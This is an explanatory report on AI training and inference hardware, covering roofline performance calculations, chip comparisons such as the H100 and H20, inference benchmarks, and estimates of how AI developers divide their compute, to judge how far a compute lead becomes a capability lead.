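# Training and inference hardware, and how far a compute lead becomes an AI capability lead

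## Training, inference and what a compute lead means

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Developers use large numbers of specialised processors, called AI chips, to train a model and then to run it for customers and for their own research. Outsiders can estimate a company's stock of chips from sales figures and data centres, but they seldom see its unreleased models. So forecasters tend to infer how capable a company's models are from how many chips it has. A typical claim is that a developer with five times its rival's compute will be a certain number of months ahead.

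A compute lead is the ratio of one side's computing capacity to the other's. A capability lead is how many months earlier one side reaches a given level of measured model performance. Converting the ratio into months takes several steps, and the simple claim that a compute lead becomes a capability lead omits most of them.

Some forecasters also expect a compute lead to become a capability lead. *Why America Wins*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to explain why a fivefold compute advantage between two countries would produce a lead of only three to six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes compute as the principal unit for measuring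 technological competition between the United States and China.

The AI Futures Project explains the small lead by noting that many companies share each country's chips, and that what matters is how much compute a single project can concentrate. This correction is sensible, but it only changes the size of the ratio and still treats every unit of compute as equally good for any job.

Dean (2025) states that assumption in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. He counts chips in H100-equivalents, expressing each chip's peak arithmetic performance as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. He says this measure is most directly relevant to training and is also "a strong proxy" for inference, the running of a finished model. Whether it is a strong proxy for inference depends on the chips.

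A lead in total compute can overstate a lead in training compute. Suppose a rival owns 100 H100-equivalents that can both train and run models, and the leader owns 100 of the same kind plus 400 that can only run finished models. The leader has five times the rival's total compute, but both have 100 units that can train a new model. The leader still has an indirect advantage in training, though far less than a factor of five, because it can serve all its users from the 400 and put the whole 100 into training, while the rival has to hold some of its chips back for customers.

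The chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom handles only inference, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI says its Jalapeno AI chip delivers faster responses than rivals*, and OpenAI plans to deploy it in small volumes by the end of 2026. Most chips can do both training and inference, but with different efficiency, and are called "training-suited" or "inference-suited" according to which job their design favours. Even so, the world's training and inference capacity can grow at different rates. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold while raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The two figures would be the same if a unit of compute were equally good at every job.

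### What happens in training and in inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training updates the parameters, and inference uses them, unchanged, to produce outputs.

Pre-training is the first and best-known stage. At every position in a huge collection of text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Software compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly, then repeats the process with more text. Because the text already exists, the chips can work on thousands of positions at the same time without waiting for the model to write anything.

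Reinforcement learning usually comes later, as part of post-training. The model is given a task, such as a mathematics problem or a bug to fix, and generates attempts at it, called rollouts. A checking program or another model scores the rollouts, and the developer updates the parameters to make the better ones more likely. Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning uses text that the model must first generate.

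Reinforcement learning includes both training and inference. The update is training in the narrow sense, while the rollouts are inference, even though no customer sees them. A forecaster who counts all of reinforcement learning as training will therefore misjudge which chips it needs. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute and policy then at the RAND Corporation, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from the end of 2024, that the line between training and deployment would become increasingly fuzzy. He pointed to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, game-playing systems that improved by playing against themselves.

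Inference has two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole input in parallel, including the question, any attached documents and the conversation so far. It stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that it does not have to compute them again. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a model cannot generate a whole answer at once, however much hardware it runs on.

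Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters. A typical request in the example has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The weights take up 500 gigabytes in the assumed format, and the chips have to move them from memory to the processing units before calculating anything. One transfer serves all 8,000 input tokens in prefill, but in decode the chips have to repeat it for every step, and each step yields one token per user. They also have to reread each user's KV cache, which grows as the answer gets longer.

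Operators reduce this problem by batching, which means generating tokens for many users in the same step so that one transfer of the weights serves them all. Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache traffic, because each user has a separate cache. In the Kimi example, the cache for one request is a little over a quarter of a gigabyte. That is small compared with the weights, but the caches for two thousand users together are about as large as the weights. Long documents and long chains of reasoning make each cache larger.

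### Which part of the hardware limits which job

A chip's headline figure is its arithmetic speed, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles the throughput, so FLOP/s figures for 4-bit and 16-bit operations are not comparable.

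Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, measured in terabytes per second. Memory capacity is how much data that memory can hold. In most AI chips, both depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of fast memory beside the processor. No single chip can hold or train a frontier model, so the speed at which chips can pass data to each other also matters.

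Epoch AI uses a simple rule to relate arithmetic to bandwidth. A chip can calculate and fetch data at the same time, so the time a job takes is roughly the longer of the two:

time = max(time to do the arithmetic, time to move the data)

Which term is larger depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte read from memory. When intensity is high, a faster processor speeds up the job but extra memory bandwidth does not. When it is low, only extra bandwidth helps, because the processor already spends much of its time idle, even if its rated FLOP/s is high.

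Prefill has high intensity because each weight, once read, is used for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is the limit. Pre-training is similar, since it also processes long stretches of existing text in parallel, but it places heavy demands on the links between chips. Thousands of chips work on one model, each with its share of the data or parameters, and they have to combine their results before the next step can begin. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that if the links are slow, the chips spend too much time waiting for data.

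Decode has low arithmetic intensity. It does little calculation per token but reads a lot of data from memory, so memory bandwidth normally limits it. Capacity also matters, because the memory must hold the weights and the KV cache of every user in the batch. More memory therefore allows a larger batch, which produces more tokens each time the weights are read. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim likewise described HBM as more important for deployment than for training. Reinforcement learning rollouts are mostly decode, so they also depend on memory bandwidth and capacity.

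Arithmetic can limit inference as well as training. Operators can use the arithmetic units that sit idle during decode to start on the next users' prefill. The limit then depends on the total arithmetic relative to the total data movement, and in Epoch AI's model a large enough batch makes arithmetic the limit again. Speculative decoding, another common technique, also increases the arithmetic done per byte of data moved, by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance between arithmetic, bandwidth and capacity in agent inference shifts substantially with the model's architecture and with the use, such as a chatbot or a program that operates a computer. Links between chips matter for inference too, because a large model runs on many chips at once. For these reasons Li (2026), in *Changing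 how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. No single conversion factor between training compute and inference compute will hold for every model and every kind of request.

### From pre-training to reasoning models

For about a decade, forecasters could ignore most of this without losing much accuracy. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Heim, describes scaling from 2012 to 2023 as training ever-larger models on ever-larger datasets. Capability followed pre-training compute fairly closely, and pre-training depends on arithmetic and the links between chips, so FLOP/s was a reasonable guide to capability.

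In 2024, developers began to use reinforcement learning to train models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first of these reasoning models, o1, that September, and several other developers followed within months (Epoch AI, *Keeping up with the GPTs*, 2026). Developers could now improve performance by using more compute while a model was answering, as well as by using more compute to train it.

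The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, shows the size of the change. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores about 130. The full o1, released a month later, scores about 142. Epoch AI's estimate of o1's training compute, which it acknowledges is speculative, assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. If so, reinforcement learning and longer answers added about 12 points without a new pre-training run, about three times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o over the previous twenty months.

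The broader trend points the same way, though less clearly. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, and links this to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. But the faster growth began five months before the o1 preview, so reasoning models are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Generated tokens thus became an input to capability. A developer needs them for rollouts during training and again when the model is in use. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim gave the example of a model that used to answer in one second and now takes ten, during which nobody else can use those processors. In research, models already write training data for other models and increasingly help engineers build the next system. Heim argued that a developer with ten times the compute has in effect ten times as many AI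 agents working for it. That holds only if the extra compute can run agents, which depends on inference capacity, and if ten times the agents produce something like ten times the useful work, which is a much larger assumption. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from such research agents "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" so far, and expected that to change within a few years.

Pre-training remained important. Heim expected the two routes to coexist, since larger models tend to reason better. But a lead in chips that are good at pre-training and a lead in chips that are good at decoding now both add to capability, in different ways and probably at different rates, so a single number no longer adequately describes a compute lead.

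### The order of the steps

To check the claim about five times the compute, a forecaster starts by measuring how much pre-training, prefill and decode work the chips can do. This may give several ratios instead of one.

A developer must divide its chips among serving customers, experiments, large training runs and reinforcement learning. A lead in inference capacity that goes entirely to serving customers does not directly improve the next model. Epoch AI finds that most of AI developers' compute spending goes to experiments, not to the final training runs that outsiders usually count. How much inference-suited chips can contribute to training depends on the share of reinforcement learning that consists of generating rollouts.

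The forecaster can use those estimates to test whether the mix of chips limits capability at all. A developer with too few chips suited to inference can often move general-purpose ones from another job, as both the leader and the rival could in the invented case. The mix reduces capability only to the extent that such moves are difficult or impossible. If they are easy, a plain count of H100-equivalents may be good enough.

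A forecaster can sensibly convert capacity into months only after that, and the conversion is not proportional. A rival can copy published methods or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Epoch AI thinks training on outputs probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. However, comparing only the newest pair of models may understate a lead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) observes that limits on compute affect any one training run less than they affect the whole ecosystem, which includes the experiments a developer can run and the users it can serve. To compare two countries, the forecaster has to repeat all of this for many developers and decide how much of each country's compute any one of them could use.

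## Measuring what a chip or a fleet can do for each job

A job on a chip takes roughly as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement. That rule leads directly to a formula for how fast the chip will run a given job. Suppose the job needs F operations and D bytes from memory, and the chip can do P operations and read W bytes per second. The arithmetic takes F/P seconds and the reading takes D/W seconds. Dividing F by the larger of the two gives the speed that the chip achieves:

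achieved FLOP/s = min(P, W × I)

Here I is the arithmetic intensity, F/D. Engineers call this formula the roofline because its graph of speed against intensity rises in a straight line and then stays flat at the peak. The graph bends where I equals P/W, and the limit on speed changes there from bandwidth to arithmetic.

### The H100 and the H20

During decode, the chip does one multiplication and one addition with every weight for each sequence in the batch. A batch of B sequences therefore needs 2B operations per weight. If each weight takes up two bytes, the intensity is B operations per byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of P/W.

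Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second (TFLOP/s). SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference guide from a chip research firm, lists its memory capacity as 80 gigabytes and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing the 989 TFLOP/s by the bandwidth gives a threshold of about 295 sequences. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China under American export rules, has about 148 TFLOP/s but a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, so its threshold is 37. One H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100 by peak arithmetic alone.

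Take a model with 30 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights occupy 60 gigabytes and fit on either chip, and each output token needs 60 billion operations. If both chips run at their rated speeds and read nothing but weights, the roofline gives these totals:

| Sequences in the batch | H100, output tokens per second | H20, output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 67 |
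| 16 | 890 | 1,070 |
| 44 | 2,460 | 2,470 |
| 128 | 7,150 | 2,470 |
| 295 or more | 16,500 | 2,470 |

The H20 is about a fifth faster up to its threshold of 37 sequences, because memory bandwidth limits both chips and the H20 has more of it. The H100 overtakes it at around 44 sequences and ends up 6.7 times faster. With a single sequence, the H100's utilisation (the share of peak FLOP/s that a workload uses) is about a third of one percent.

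Prefill has a high arithmetic intensity, roughly 8,000 operations per byte for an input of 8,000 tokens, so the H100 reads such an input 6.7 times faster than the H20 at any batch size. Pre-training also has a high intensity, so a forecaster can estimate a chip's capacity for it by multiplying peak FLOP/s, at the precision the developer trains in, by the utilisation the developer can reach.

### What moves the threshold

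The simple threshold ignores the KV cache. Let A be the operations per token, M the bytes of weights and K the bytes of cache per user. In each decode step the chip does B × A operations and reads M + B × K bytes, so

I = (B × A) / (M + B × K)

As the batch grows, the weights matter less and the intensity rises toward A/K but never exceeds it. If A/K is lower than the chip's P/W, decode can't reach the arithmetic limit at any batch size.

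Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model has a cache as large as the one Epoch AI calculates for Kimi K2.6, 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. The ceiling is then 60 billion divided by 280 million, or 214 operations per byte. The H100 needs 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so it can't reach its peak on this job. The H20 needs only 37, so it can easily reach its own.

The caches also have to fit in memory. Once the weights are loaded, an H100 has 20 gigabytes left, enough for 71 users with 8,000 tokens each. An H20, with 96 gigabytes in total, has 36 left, enough for 128 such users. At 32,000 tokens per user, the numbers fall to 17 and 32. Joining eight chips with a fast link leaves much more room for caches per chip, because the group needs only one copy of the weights. The next table gives each chip's output when caches fill all the remaining memory, excluding the time the chips spend passing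 data to each other.

| Setting | H100, output tokens per second per chip | H20, output tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, 8,000 tokens per user | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| One chip, 32,000 tokens per user | 720 | 1,340 |
| Eight linked chips, 8,000 tokens per user | 10,800 | 2,500 |
| Eight linked chips, 32,000 tokens per user | 2,700 | 2,500 |

For the same model, an H100's performance can range from about half that of an H20 to more than four times as much.

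All these figures are for decode alone. A request with 32,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens takes about 3.3 seconds of a single H100's time if the chip has to read the whole input afresh, and about 13.7 seconds of an H20's. If 31,000 of the input tokens are already in the cache, the H20 needs less time, about 1.15 seconds compared with about 1.45 for the H100. Cached input is normal for an AI agent, which adds a little text to a long history at every step, but rare for a chatbot that receives a new document with each question.

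Mixture-of-experts models raise the threshold. Such a model consists largely of separate blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. In a large batch, however, different tokens need different experts, and the chips end up reading nearly all the weights. They do one thirty-first of the arithmetic that a dense model of the same size would need, but they move almost as much data. Counting the weights alone, the threshold becomes

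B = (P/W) × (bytes per weight / 2) × (total parameters / active parameters)

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips joined by fast links, has 720,000 TFLOP/s at 4-bit precision and 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. With 4-bit weights, a dense model would have to process about 310 sequences at once before arithmetic, rather than bandwidth, limited its speed. Kimi K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model, would need almost 10,000. Few single chips could hold that many users' caches, so mixture-of-experts models run better on systems in which many chips share a fast link. The experts sit on different chips, and each token has to go to the right ones and back in every layer.

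Low-precision formats affect both sides of the formula. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights halves the bytes that the chip has to read, and on the H100 it also doubles the peak arithmetic rate. The threshold therefore stays at 295, and the chip produces up to twice as many tokens at any batch size. The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. It can store weights in 4 bits and read them faster, but it has to convert them to a wider format before calculating, so it gains only in small batches. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the GB200, has 4-bit arithmetic and gains at every batch size, if the model still works well at that precision.

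Speculative decoding, by contrast, lowers the batch size at which the H100 overtakes the H20. If the large model checks four guessed tokens per user in one pass, a batch of 11 requires as much arithmetic as an ordinary batch of 44, so the crossover would come at 11 instead of 44. The technique uses spare arithmetic capacity, and the H20 has little of it. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size and raise total throughput, including prefill, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

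Epoch AI's model of a GB200 rack combines most of these effects. For a request with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, reading the weights a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and reading the caches adds about half a millisecond per user. All the arithmetic, including prefill, takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. The memory reads and the arithmetic therefore take equally long at about 870 users. If the operator overlaps them, increasing the batch beyond that point slows every request without raising throughput. With 25,000 input tokens the crossover falls to 130 users, because prefill arithmetic grows faster than input length. Decode alone is limited by memory bandwidth at every batch size in the model.

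Real systems do not reach their rated speeds. Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, on Nvidia chips. The best fit used 65% of the rated arithmetic, 30% of the rated bandwidth and a fixed delay of five milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. If the same percentages held for an H100, they would also raise the point at which arithmetic becomes the limit from 295 sequences to around 640. The 30% probably understates what the memory itself can do, because it also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data, which Epoch AI's model does not treat separately.

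### Chips built for one job

A chip designer has limited silicon area, power and budget for memory, and the roofline shows what performance each way of allocating them gives. Google split the eighth generation of its TPU, the AI chip it designs for its own data centres, into the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The 8i has less peak arithmetic throughput in exchange for more and faster memory. The 8t has more arithmetic throughput and connects into much larger groups, which pre-training needs, but it has less memory for caches.

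Cerebras, an American chip company, made a more extreme choice. It turns a whole silicon wafer into one chip and keeps the model in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, so that weights do not have to come from HBM. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* compares Cerebras's latest chip, the WSE-3, with the H100. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, about half the H100's memory, but its bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second is about 6,000 times higher. It can therefore generate text very quickly for a handful of users, a job that would leave nearly all of an H100's arithmetic units idle.

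Cerebras wafers trade memory capacity for speed. Kimi K2.6's weights alone, in 4-bit form, would fill twelve of them. One agent with a history of 262,000 tokens would need another nine gigabytes of cache, a fifth of a wafer. The wafers can also train models, but their design is most useful where customers will pay extra for fast answers.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU also relies on SRAM, but its chips are much smaller. Each holds less than a gigabyte, so a model of Kimi's size has to be spread across many hundreds of them. Nvidia intends the LPU to work alongside its ordinary GPUs, which have the memory for long caches and the compute for prefill. An LPU is hard to count by itself because its output depends on the chips it works with.

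The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter, reported on 26 August that OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, does more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell and comes close to its successor, Rubin, on cost per token. The measurements are OpenAI's own, but SemiAnalysis checked them in its laboratory, which makes them stronger evidence than an ordinary launch claim. They are still hard to use in a forecast of capacity. A forecaster can use work per watt to estimate how much OpenAI could generate from a given supply of electricity, but not how much one chip generates or how well the chip would handle a model or context length outside the tests. The advantage also cannot matter much for OpenAI's total capacity until the company has installed the chips in large numbers.

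### From a chip to a fleet

The simplest way to measure a fleet is to add up each specification separately. Epoch AI does this for memory bandwidth by multiplying each quarter's shipments of a chip by that chip's bandwidth. This involves some guesswork because Nvidia's accounts combine sales of the H100 and the H200, which have different memory. Epoch AI therefore models the switch from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve fitted to six public data points.

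Separate totals for arithmetic and memory bandwidth show why a fleet has no single size. If one developer owns 1,000 H100s and another owns 5,000 H20s, the second has three-quarters of the first one's peak arithmetic and six times its memory bandwidth. The second is therefore somewhat behind in pre-training and prefill, but far ahead in decoding small batches. A forecaster who reports only one of these totals is assuming which job matters.

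Adding up specifications can also overstate what a fleet can do, because spare arithmetic on one chip cannot always be combined with spare bandwidth on another. Take one H100 and one H20, each decoding batches of 100 sequences with two-byte weights. The H100, limited by bandwidth, achieves 335 TFLOP/s, and the H20, limited by arithmetic, achieves 148, for a total of 483. Applying the roofline to their pooled specifications gives 735, about 50% more. A developer can recover some of the difference by giving each chip the work that suits it, but the pooled figure is right only if the developer recovers all of it. It is safer to calculate the output of each type of chip and then add the outputs.

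Epoch AI used that method to estimate the output of the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. These roughly 3.4 million chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity by FLOP/s. Running a model like Kimi K2.6, they could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second if each request had 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion at 25,000 input tokens, and 500 million at 128,000. Because making the input 16 times longer cut the output by a factor of 40, a figure for a fleet's token output is incomplete without the length of the requests.

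Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, compares chips on one standard request. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. An agent deep into a long task makes requests like this, which put most of the load on memory. The index accounts for arithmetic, memory, communication and support for low-precision formats.

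By this measure one GB300 is worth eight H200s, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. A rough calculation shows how memory can contribute to this gap. A GB300 has about twice the memory of an H200. At Kimi K2.6's rate, a history of 262,000 tokens needs about 9.2 gigabytes of cache. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, and after loading 500 gigabytes of weights it can hold about 68 such histories, or 8.5 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and needs the same 500 for weights, so it can hold about 30 per chip. Each GB300 can therefore hold the histories of more than three times as many users, before counting any difference in speed. Li's model also includes speed and precision, and its factor of eight will not apply to a small model that leaves most of an H200's memory free.

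The 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running agents comes from applying this index to all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 and by the second quarter of 2026. Given the uncertainty about shipments, there is a 90% probability that the figure is between 4.2 and 5.1, so that uncertainty doesn't explain why peak arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. They made up 50% of the world's peak arithmetic by mid-2026 but 73% of its capacity for running agents, according to iXBT. Google's TPU v7 contributed about 14% of that capacity.

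Those two shares imply that a unit of peak arithmetic in a Blackwell chip supports about 2.7 times as much agent work as a unit in the rest of the world's stock. A developer with only Blackwell chips could therefore run almost three times as many agents as one with the same number of H100-equivalents in an average mix of other chips. Counting H100-equivalents understates a developer's lead in inference when its larger fleet is also the newer one, and overstates it when the larger fleet is older.

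The fast growth probably will not last. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, a slower rate of growth than that of the whole stock. In Li's model, Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin VR200, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 per chip, while the GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. In May, Epoch AI expected inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold per year, based on requests that the chips had to process from the beginning. The two estimates cover different chips and requests, but a forecaster who needs a rate for several years ahead has more reason to use something near 3.4 than 4.6.

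### How measured results compare

The index measures what the hardware could do, without accounting for the quality of the software. In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the throughput that the index predicted. Such a shortfall matters much more for comparing fleets if it varies between chips, which is likely, because Nvidia's chips have had more years of software work than most of their rivals. This single test on one Nvidia chip can't show how much the shortfall varies.

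Benchmarks that run real models on real systems can help. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the firm's InferenceX as an independent, vendor-neutral benchmark that anyone can reproduce. The benchmark tests many combinations of chip and software, both with fixed request lengths and with AgentX, a set of long coding sessions in which an agent takes many turns. Chip makers are nonetheless close to the project. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters* includes an endorsement from a Google vice-president, who welcomes benchmarks that "highlight the cost efficiency and interactivity of Google TPUs". Open code makes results harder to skew, but a vendor can still put more effort into preparing its chips for a public test than an ordinary customer would.

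Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* comes closer to the situation that Li models. The benchmark replays recorded sessions of coding agents, in which the history grows with each turn, sometimes beyond 100,000 tokens. The system takes earlier turns from the cache and processes only the new ones. The benchmark measures how many agents a system can run at once while meeting set targets for speed and for the wait before the first token.

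Nvidia reports on its own blog that, in this benchmark, a GB300 rack running DeepSeek-V4-Pro supported up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. A GB300 also draws more power than an H200, so the difference per chip must be larger than 20, compared with eight in Li's index. Several things could explain the gap between the two figures. The benchmark's requests average about 27,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the context in the index. A speed target can force an older system to use very small batches, which sharply reduces its output. Nvidia also credits its result partly to software that spreads the experts over all 72 chips and overlaps communication with arithmetic. Finally, "up to" indicates that 20 is the most favourable case. The result is good evidence that a rack-scale system can beat its predecessor by much more than peak FLOP/s suggests. But 20 is too high as a conversion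 factor for a whole fleet, and Li's eight is a better starting point because Li has no product to sell.

EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) announces a newer benchmark that is independent of chip makers. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, runs the project with other researchers at Edinburgh and at Imperial College London, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds it. The benchmark covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. It measures the whole system, including the time an agent spends waiting for its tools, when the AI chip may be idle. The researchers decline to rank the chips because "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same."

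### The usual errors

Peak FLOP/s misleads most when the precisions differ. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at 9,000 TFLOP/s, about nine times the H100's 989, but the first number is for 4-bit operations and the second for 16-bit ones. The B200's memory is a little over twice as large and only 2.4 times as fast, so a small batch in the same number format would run about 2.4 times faster on it. No batch at 16-bit precision would run nine times faster. The number of chips is an even cruder measure. Epoch AI's data summary, *AI chips*, reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in the third quarter of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

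Product announcements often make the mistake of quoting performance at only one batch size. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* includes two InferenceX runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro with very different results. With one request at a time on B300 chips, the user received 216 tokens per second. With 64 requests at a time on B200 chips, each user received 40, for a system total of about 2,560. The runs used different chips, but that difference is much too small to explain a twelvefold gap in total output. Two companies advertising these figures may therefore have similar hardware. Total output matters more for estimating how many rollouts or research agents a fleet can support, subject to some minimum speed, since an agent that writes too slowly delays whatever depends on it.

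A chip's measured performance depends on its software, so results go out of date as the software improves. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) point out in *InferenceMAX™*, the launch article for the benchmark now called InferenceX, that hardware improves in yearly steps while the software that runs on it improves continuously. A result from last spring may understate what the same chips can do in autumn, and comparing an old result for one chip with a new result for another mixes hardware and software progress. Tests from the same month, on the same model and with the same speed target, avoid that problem, but they still measure only public software. A large developer that writes its own may get considerably more out of the same chips, and outsiders cannot directly observe how much.

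## Estimating how a developer divides its compute

Two developers with the same amount of compute can progress at very different rates if one has many more customers to serve. Forecasters usually account for this by splitting compute into training and inference, but those two categories combine four different uses.

### Four uses of compute

Final training runs produce the models that a developer releases. Research experiments include small trial runs, failed runs and complete models that the developer never releases. Internal inference is inference for the developer's own use, such as generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, producing synthetic training data and running its researchers' coding agents. Serving is inference for customers, whether or not they pay.

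Company accounts normally group final training runs, experiments and internal inference under research and development (R&D), and report serving customers separately. This shows whether computation was for the developer or its customers, but not which kind of chip suits it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) similarly distinguishes inference for external deployment from inference within a lab's training programme, and argues that the consequences for governance depend on which grows.

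Let s be the share of a developer's compute that serves customers, and g the share of its R&D compute that consists of generation. Then

inference share = s + (1 − s) × g

Let g be the share of non-serving compute used for inference. If half of a developer's compute goes to serving, inference takes 55% of the total when g is 10% and 80% when g is 60%. If a third goes to serving, the same values of g give 40% and 73%. A developer with a smaller serving share can therefore have a larger inference share overall if its g is high enough.

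Developers rarely disclose anything like g, and it may be changing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 5 October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. That rate would multiply the spending by about 4,000 in a year, so it can't last. If the spending started from almost nothing, it may still be a small part of the total.

### How much compute the largest developers use

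Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers had for research, training and serving at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
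| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI has from its power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Because OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. An H100 with its share of the surrounding equipment draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100s. The 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s if OpenAI had only those, or the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s if it had only GB200s. Epoch AI also allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for chips.

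As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the hourly price of chips. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate from electricity. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000, so OpenAI's compute may have grown by a factor of about 3 to 4.5 during 2025.

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, most of the uncertainty is about how their parent companies divide up their chips. Epoch AI has fairly good estimates of the chips Google and Meta own, but has to guess what share goes to the labs rather than to cloud customers, advertising and recommendations. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds of Google's operating chips.

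The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute by the medians in the table, but its reported cloud spending for 2025 was 2.4 times Anthropic's. The ratios could differ because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and uses many Amazon and Google chips, which are probably cheaper to rent. A forecaster who converts OpenAI's compute lead into months of capability lead would get quite different answers from the two ratios.

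All the estimates count the chips that a developer had available, including any that sat idle, by their peak 8-bit arithmetic.

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving in 2025, according to reported figures that Epoch AI relies on. Each half cost about $8 billion and came to somewhat under 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. In 2024, R&D took a larger share, about $5 billion of a reported $6.8 billion.

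Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus for a stock market listing. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of that, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Free access to Claude models took at most another 7%. That leaves about two-thirds for training, research and internal use, which the prospectus does not break down further. The share spent on serving paying customers fell sharply while Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, so a forecaster can't infer that share from revenue growth.

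### Final runs are a small part of research

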